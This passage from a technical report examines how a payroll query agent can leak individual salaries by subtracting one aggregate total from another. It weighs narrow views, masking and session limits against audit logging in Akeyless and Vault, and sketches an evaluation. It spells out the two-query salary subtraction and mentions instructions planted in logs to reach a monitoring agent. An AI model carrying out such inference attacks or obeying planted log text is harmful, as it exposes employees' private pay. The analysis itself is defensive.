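They stress that a rating of "none" describes the 89 sources they reviewed and doesn't prove that no such mechanism exists. Their ten families also leave out the older database methods. They regard tracker attacks as an analogy for the agent problem, and say that query auditing and added noise don't carry over directly to agents that combine calendars, emails and records from many tools. This is fair, but those methods were designed for cases like a payroll table that returns totals. Given the "none" rating, the company can't expect its agent platform to supply a limit, but it may still be able to build one for this table.

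Surapani and colleagues also consider the requirement less urgent for a single agent with fixed tools inside one organisation, because few parties delegate authority to one another. The payroll agent fits that description, but the subtraction needs only one agent, one tool and one user. The risk for payroll depends on how freely the user can choose groups of people, which a short chain of delegation doesn't restrict.

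Another difficulty with a limit tied to the task is that the task itself may require a disclosure that breaks company policy. The analyst asked how much recent hiring had added to the legal department's budget. With only one new hire, the answer is that person's salary. The limit therefore has to specify which facts no task may reveal, as well as the scope of the current task.

Surapani and colleagues rate this requirement the hardest of the seven to express formally. A program can track which sources contributed to an answer, but it can't determine from that what someone could infer from the answer.

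### What narrower access can achieve

A company that sells brokers can reply that a good configuration leaves a determined user very little to combine. Narrow roles remove tables and columns, row limits reduce what each query returns, and masking hides sensitive values that the other two miss. Some of these measures help much more than others.

Narrow roles help most. Suppose the analysts can filter payroll totals by ten departments, 15 hiring years, eight job titles and four offices, and can leave any filter open. They can ask about 11 × 16 × 9 × 5, or 7,920, groups, many of which overlap. The view described earlier gives one total for each department, so there are at most ten totals, and no employee is counted in two of them. Subtracting one department's total from another's reveals nothing about any individual. But totals still change when somebody joins, and the analysts can no longer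 ask most of the questions that made the agent useful.

A cap on the number of rows in each result slows down an agent that is copying a table, but it doesn't restrict totals, because a total is a single row however many people it covers. A rule limiting which employees' rows a user may read is more useful. If a manager can query only a team of eight, the manager's queries put only those eight people at risk. The rule doesn't help when the user is an analyst whose job covers the whole company.

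Masking is the weakest of the three against combined answers, because the figure that needs hiding never appears in any single result. It also depends on recognising what to hide. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* tested a filter that transforms protected values on their way to an unauthorised recipient. The filter left 29% of the values readable, and in over 95% of those cases it had failed to detect the value. It left 56% readable among facts that are sensitive only in context, such as a legal strategy.

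Disguising numbers instead of removing them can also leak information across requests. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) studied 60 simulated firms that each asked a language model 16 questions involving the same price and cost, disguising the figures before sending them. When a firm drew a new random disguise for every question, an attacker who linked the questions recovered more as their number grew. When it reused one disguise, recovery stayed near the level for a single question. This is further evidence for reusing a noisy answer instead of drawing fresh noise.

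Hiding names may not be enough if records can still be linked. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) examined agents whose stored records from separate sessions reveal a sensitive relationship when combined. Weakening the cues that linked those records reduced disclosure. A broker that always replaces an employee's name with the same code preserves such a link, so an analyst could gather facts under that code until they identify the employee. For payroll, it is simpler to leave individual rows out of the results.

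So the brokers' reply is sound for fixed reports but weak for open-ended questions. Limiting what an agent can combine makes a leak less likely and reduces the number of people it can affect. But this can replace a session limit only when the permitted answers can't single anyone out, and per-request rules alone don't guarantee that.

### A test of both approaches

Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that runs an agent across databases, files, memory and other tools under a single privacy policy. Payroll needs only a smaller test, with one agent, one model and one database of invented employees. Three configurations would answer most of the dispute:

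| Configuration | What the agent may query | What the broker remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Per-request rules | any total for five or more people | nothing |
| Session limits | any total for five or more people | every total already released, to any user |
| Narrow view | one total for each department | nothing |

In every configuration, some users would do ordinary budget work and others would be rewarded for learning a named colleague's salary. The second group should include people who lead the agent question by question and people who give it a broad goal, because the two approaches produced very different results in DB-GPT. Members of this group should also be able to start new sessions, work in pairs and return after the payroll has changed.

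The main measure should be the number of salaries recovered to within, say, 1%, and not whether the attack had any unauthorised effect. Some guesses will be right without any help from the agent. In *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, background knowledge alone was enough to recover 20% of the profit margins. The test therefore needs a control group that knows the company's pay bands but can't use the agent:

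**extra recovery = share recovered with the agent − share recovered without it**

It also needs far more than 25 attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recovery from 12% to 4%, which are the BigQuery and Databricks rates when the agent plans, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent attempts in each configuration is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.12 − 0.04)² ≈ 176**

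The test should also count the legitimate tasks that users finish. It should report separately on tasks that depend on comparing overlapping groups, such as measuring the effect of new hires or the change since last month, because an average could hide the damage to them. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, weakening the links between records barely changed the overall completion rate, although it could remove connections that some tasks needed. If session limits protected salaries only by refusing nearly all comparisons of overlapping groups, the company would do better to give analysts the narrow view, which is cheaper to run and easier to audit.

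## Whether audit logs make up for what the rules let through

A company could allow comparisons of overlapping groups, record every query and investigate anyone who seems to be working out salaries. Logging adds little overhead and doesn't block any legitimate questions. But a log helps only if somebody finds the revealing queries in it, and by then the agent has already answered them.

### Three permissions that are easy to confuse

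Akeyless controls access to the dashboard of past agent sessions with a reporting right, which is separate from the execution right that lets an agent send queries and from permission to read the secret itself. An administrator sets the reporting right to one of three values. According to Akeyless, `none` hides the dashboard, `scoped` shows the sessions that match the role's scope, and `all` shows every session in the account.

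The reporting right doesn't limit what an agent can query. An analyst with `none` can still use the payroll agent all day, while an auditor with `all` can't run a single query without the execution right. A sensible arrangement for payroll would be:

| Person | Run queries | Read the credential | View agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget analyst | on `/payroll/analyst` | no | `none` |
| Head of human resources | on `/payroll/hr` | no | `none` |
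| Security reviewer | no | no | `scoped`, covering `/payroll` |

Akeyless defines `scoped` as access to items the user has permission to list. The reviewer therefore needs permission to list the payroll secrets, which doesn't include permission to read them.

That definition makes `scoped` a poor choice for analysts, because an analyst with permission to list `/payroll/analyst` would apparently also see colleagues' sessions on that secret. For general audit logs, Akeyless offers a narrower value, `own`, which shows only records from the user's own login method. The agent dashboard doesn't offer `own`, so an analyst who wants to check what the agent did on their behalf has to ask the reviewer.

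A company should also test the setting. In October, Akeyless (2026) fixed a fault in its separate remote-access product that let some roles with scoped reporting list every session in the account. The agent dashboard may never have had this fault, but a reviewer can check in a few minutes by logging in with a `scoped` role and looking for another department's sessions.

### What each log records

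An Akeyless session record includes the SQL, the secret's path, the outcome, the type of system, and identifiers for the agent or its MCP connection. The broker's API also accepts the name of the person behind the agent and that person's original question. Akeyless describes both fields as being for auditing but marks them as optional, so a record may contain the agent's SQL without the question that led to it.

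Vault's log covers requests for credentials. According to HashiCorp's *Audit log entry schema*, Vault writes one entry for each request and another for its response, and the two share an identifier. The entries include the time, the path, the sender's network address and the policies that allowed the request. If Vault issued a dynamic secret, the response entry also gives the lease identifier.

For delegated requests, Vault adds details from the token to the log entry. In HashiCorp's example, a code-reviewing agent reads one secret on behalf of a developer named Danielle. The entry gives the agent's name and identifier, Danielle's policy, the agent's ceiling policy and the exact path and operation that the token permitted. HashiCorp's printed extract identifies Danielle only through a policy named after her. If all the analysts shared a policy called `payroll-analyst`, its name wouldn't show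 which of them had asked. A reviewer should instead use the full entry's separate field for the identity linked to the token.

| | Akeyless session record | Vault audit entry |
|---|---|---|
| Person | optional name sent with the request | identity from the signed token |
| Agent | identifier sent with the request | registered agent named in the signed token |
| Permission | path of the secret | path, policies and authorization details |
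| SQL | yes | no |

A company that uses Vault needs PostgreSQL's own log to see the SQL, and an administrator has to turn on statement logging. The temporary username in that log can be traced to the credential request in Vault's log. The identity provider can supply a third record. For example, the sign-in service Auth0 includes the agent's identifier in its *tenant logs* when it issues a token through a delegation exchange. Somebody has to match up the three logs to connect a person and an agent to a credential and the queries that used it.

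### Whether the agent's name is genuine

The broker requires an agent identifier with every database query. In Akeyless's examples, the caller types the identifier, such as `ai-assistant-01`, into the command. Akeyless's documentation doesn't explain whether or how the gateway verifies it. The gateway does authenticate the login that sends the query, so a reviewer should trust the login more than the identifier.

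This matters most when several agents share one login. One agent's program could send queries as `ai-assistant-02` and make that other agent look responsible. The optional name of the person can be falsified in the same way if the agent's program fills it in. Akeyless advertises attribution to the originating user, and a company can test this by sending a harmless query with an invented agent and an invented person. If the dashboard shows both names without a warning, the names are not evidence of who sent the query.

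Vault instead identifies the agent from the signed delegation token, so an agent can't change its name without invalidating the signature. According to HashiCorp's *Use Vault with agentic AI*, Vault derives the audit details from the token each time the token is presented.

A signed name still proves only that the sender had the token, so anyone who steals the token can act under the agent's name until it expires. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about common mistakes in deploying agents, recommends methods that tie a token to its rightful holder, such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which also requires the sender to prove it holds a matching private key.

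### The salary subtraction in the log

Suppose the analyst asks how much recent hiring has added to the legal department's budget, and the agent runs the two queries whose difference is the new hire's salary. With the time added, the broker's records would look roughly like this:

| | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:11 | 10:02:13 |
| Secret | `/payroll/analyst` | `/payroll/analyst` |
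| Agent | `budget-agent` | `budget-agent` |
| SQL | `SELECT SUM(salary) FROM payroll WHERE department = 'Legal' HAVING COUNT(*) >= 5;` | `SELECT SUM(salary) FROM payroll WHERE department = 'Legal' AND hired < '2026-01-01' HAVING COUNT(*) >= 5;` |
| Status | success | success |

Nothing in either column looks wrong. Akeyless doesn't list results among the contents of a record, so the reviewer might not see the two totals. The record doesn't show the subtraction either, because the agent does it after the gateway returns the rows. In Vault's log, the same conversation could appear as a single credential request, since one credential is enough for both queries.

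A search for repeated queries by one analyst on one department would find this pair. It would also find many harmless comparisons, and would miss two analysts who each asked for one total. A better search groups the records by payroll table, works out which employees each total covered, and flags any two groups that differ by fewer than five people. The SQL doesn't list those employees, so the program has to look them up in the payroll as it stood at the time. For n totals, the number of pairs to compare is:

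**pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2**

At 600 totals a day, 20 working days produce 12,000 totals and nearly 72 million pairs, which a program can compare but a person reading a dashboard can't. Comparing pairs also misses combinations of three or more totals, which can only be detected with the linear algebra used in query auditing.

But a program that can find the pair of queries in the log at 10:03 could have refused the second one at 10:02:13, as query auditing does. If the check runs afterwards, the analyst gets both answers and can work out the new hire's salary.

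A search must also return every record. Akeyless's October release fixed another fault in the remote-access product: a list of sessions could silently omit some that had started in the same millisecond. An agent can easily send two queries that close together, so a company should check that its own search finds both.

### The log can reveal what the rules withheld

Suppose the head of human resources asks an agent to record a raise, and it runs `UPDATE payroll SET salary = 92000 WHERE name = 'Carla';`. The broker stores this SQL, including Carla's new salary. An analyst whose reporting right is `all` can read the salary in the dashboard without querying the database, so the input rules have nothing to check. `mask-pay` doesn't hide it either, because it applies only to what the gateway returns to an agent.

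A query can reveal sensitive information even without the figures it returns. If human resources asks for the combined notice pay of three named people, anyone who reads the request can guess that the company plans to dismiss them. If the broker also records the original question, that may reveal even more, because people explain their reasons to agents in ordinary sentences.

Agents may read these logs too. Booth and colleagues list analysing security information as a possible use of agents in their project, and rate the risk as elevated because the data is so sensitive. An agent with access to every session could summarise unusual activity for a security team, but it could also tell a curious member of that team what Carla earns. Logs also contain text written by other people, so an instruction planted in a recorded query might reach the agent meant to detect it. Such an agent should have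 `scoped` reporting and no tool for sending data outside the company.

Redaction reduces these risks. By default, Vault replaces tokens and other sensitive values in its log with keyed hashes, which nobody can turn back into the originals. A reviewer who already has a value can use Vault to hash it, then search the log for a match. If an administrator turns on the `log_raw` setting, Vault records the sensitive values themselves.

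Hashing protects passwords better than salaries. Nobody can guess a random 20-character password, but there are only 180,001 whole-number salaries from 20,000 to 200,000, and anyone allowed to compute the hashes could try them all. For payroll, the broker should remove individual figures from the log and keep the facts needed to detect a combination, such as which employees a total covered.

### Keeping the log complete and unaltered

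People should not be able to change the logs that record their own actions. In Akeyless, a user who isn't an administrator can't create a role with more access than they have, so an analyst who can't read the payroll secret can't create a role that lets a friend read it. But the built-in administrator role has full access. A company should therefore send copies of its audit logs to a system run by different people, and check that the copies include agent sessions.

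Akeyless advertises an "immutable audit" that links the person's prompt to the policy, the session and the action. Its product documentation doesn't explain what prevents somebody from altering a record. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before:

**hash of entry i = H(entry i, hash of entry i − 1)**

H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. If someone deletes the second payroll query from the log, the fingerprints after it no longer match. An intruder who controls the logging system could recompute all of them, so the company has to keep the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach.

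A hash chain can't correct an entry that was false when the system wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, treats the origin of a record and its protection against changes as separate properties. An entry with an invented agent identifier misstates its origin however well the company protects the log. The survey found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. It also distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it, which limits what a reviewer can conclude about a planted note. If the log shows that the agent read the note and then requested every salary, the order is suspicious but doesn't prove that the note caused the request.

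A missing log entry is worse than a vague one. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault doesn't respond to requests if logging is turned on but it can't write to any of its logs. A full disk could therefore stop the payroll agent from getting credentials, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a complete record. Akeyless's documentation doesn't specify whether the gateway also refuses queries it can't record.

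It is harder to decide how long to keep the log. The analyst might ask for the legal department's total in January and again in December, after one person has joined, so a search for such pairs needs records from the whole year. But an attacker who obtained the log would also learn more from a year of queries and questions. The company could delete the wording of questions after a few months and keep the list of groups and requesters for longer. If it uses Vault, it should also avoid disabling an audit device without good reason. The old log survives, but Vault then hashes with a new secret value, so a reviewer can no longer match known values against the old entries.

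### What NIST and EU law expect

Much of this is still an open question for NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. In its concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose to link each agent's actions to its own identity and to track where prompts and input data came from. They ask how agents can log their actions and intentions so that others can verify the logs and nobody can alter them, and how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can credibly deny an action or the human approval behind it.

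NIST's later post is firmer about identity, recommending that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, because shared credentials make it impossible to tell who acted. An agent that runs under an employee's account has the same problem. The post also warns that companies often leave keys and tokens readable in their logs, and that approvals given out of habit are weak evidence of who authorised an action. The centre plans a practice guide with working examples, but its project page doesn't offer one yet.

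The EU AI Act is binding, but its logging rule covers only high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Other articles require the companies that supply and use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

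Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I) or because of how it is used (Annex III). Annex III includes AI that helps decide on hiring, promotion or dismissal. An agent that only reports department totals for budgeting is probably outside Annex III, but if managers began using it to decide who gets promoted, the company would have to reconsider whether it is high-risk.

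These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law now in force moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for Annex I. The original proposal included record-keeping under Article 12 in the delay, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The final delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes, and Article 12 is in Section 2. Even once Article 12 applies, a company could comply with it, log both payroll queries and still not notice what they reveal together.

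### Detection or prevention

Supporters of detection can point out that prevention only stops what somebody thought to forbid. A log also records attacks nobody foresaw, which shows the company what rule to write next. It may deter attacks, since an analyst who knows that a reviewer will see the queries has a reason not to attempt one. It can also limit the damage, because an administrator who notices an attack can end the session.

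How much damage it limits depends on speed. If the rules allow the general tracker, each further salary takes two queries, so an agent that runs one query a second reveals:

**salaries revealed = seconds until somebody stops it / 2**

| Time until somebody stops the agent | Salaries revealed, in a company of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 300 |
| 1 hour | 1,800 |
| Next morning, 16 hours later | all 5,000 |

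Only an automatic alarm that also ends the session would keep the number low. With a daily review, the company would learn what it had lost only afterwards. Even an instant alarm would come too late for the new hire in the legal department, whose salary can be found with only two queries.

Alarms also have a cost. Suppose analysts hold 3,000 sessions a month and three of them are deliberate attempts to learn a salary. If an alarm catches a share d of the attempts, wrongly flags a share f of the other sessions, and attempts make up a share p of all sessions, then:

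**share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

With p = 0.1%, d = 90% and f = 2%, the result is about 4%, or one real alarm in 23. The reviewer gets about 63 alarms a month, roughly three per working day, which is manageable but means questioning many innocent analysts. Surapani and colleagues argue that people must be able to trace an agent's action to a person and to contest it afterwards. An analyst accused over the legal department's totals would need a record of the original question to show that the agent chose the second query, but the broker treats the log field for that question as optional.

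For payroll, the case for prevention is stronger than the case for logging wherever an exact check exists, because the company can't undo a disclosure, whether or not the analyst meant it. Logs are more useful for what no rule can define in advance, such as a series of questions about employees' notes, and for finding mistakes in the rules.

Published evidence doesn't show how well reviewers would do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* catalogues 26 benchmarks and datasets, none of which tests a complete record from the original sources to the final action. A useful trial would hide known attempts to learn salaries among several months of ordinary queries, without telling the reviewers when. It would record the share they found, the number of false alarms, the time before someone ended each session and the salaries revealed by then. Running the same queries through a broker that checks whether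 they combine to reveal a salary before answering would show how many legitimate questions it refused.

The company would learn little about deterrence from that trial, because testers hired to extract salaries don't risk their jobs. It could estimate deterrence from its own logs by comparing how often analysts run revealing combinations before and after it announces that somebody reads the logs.
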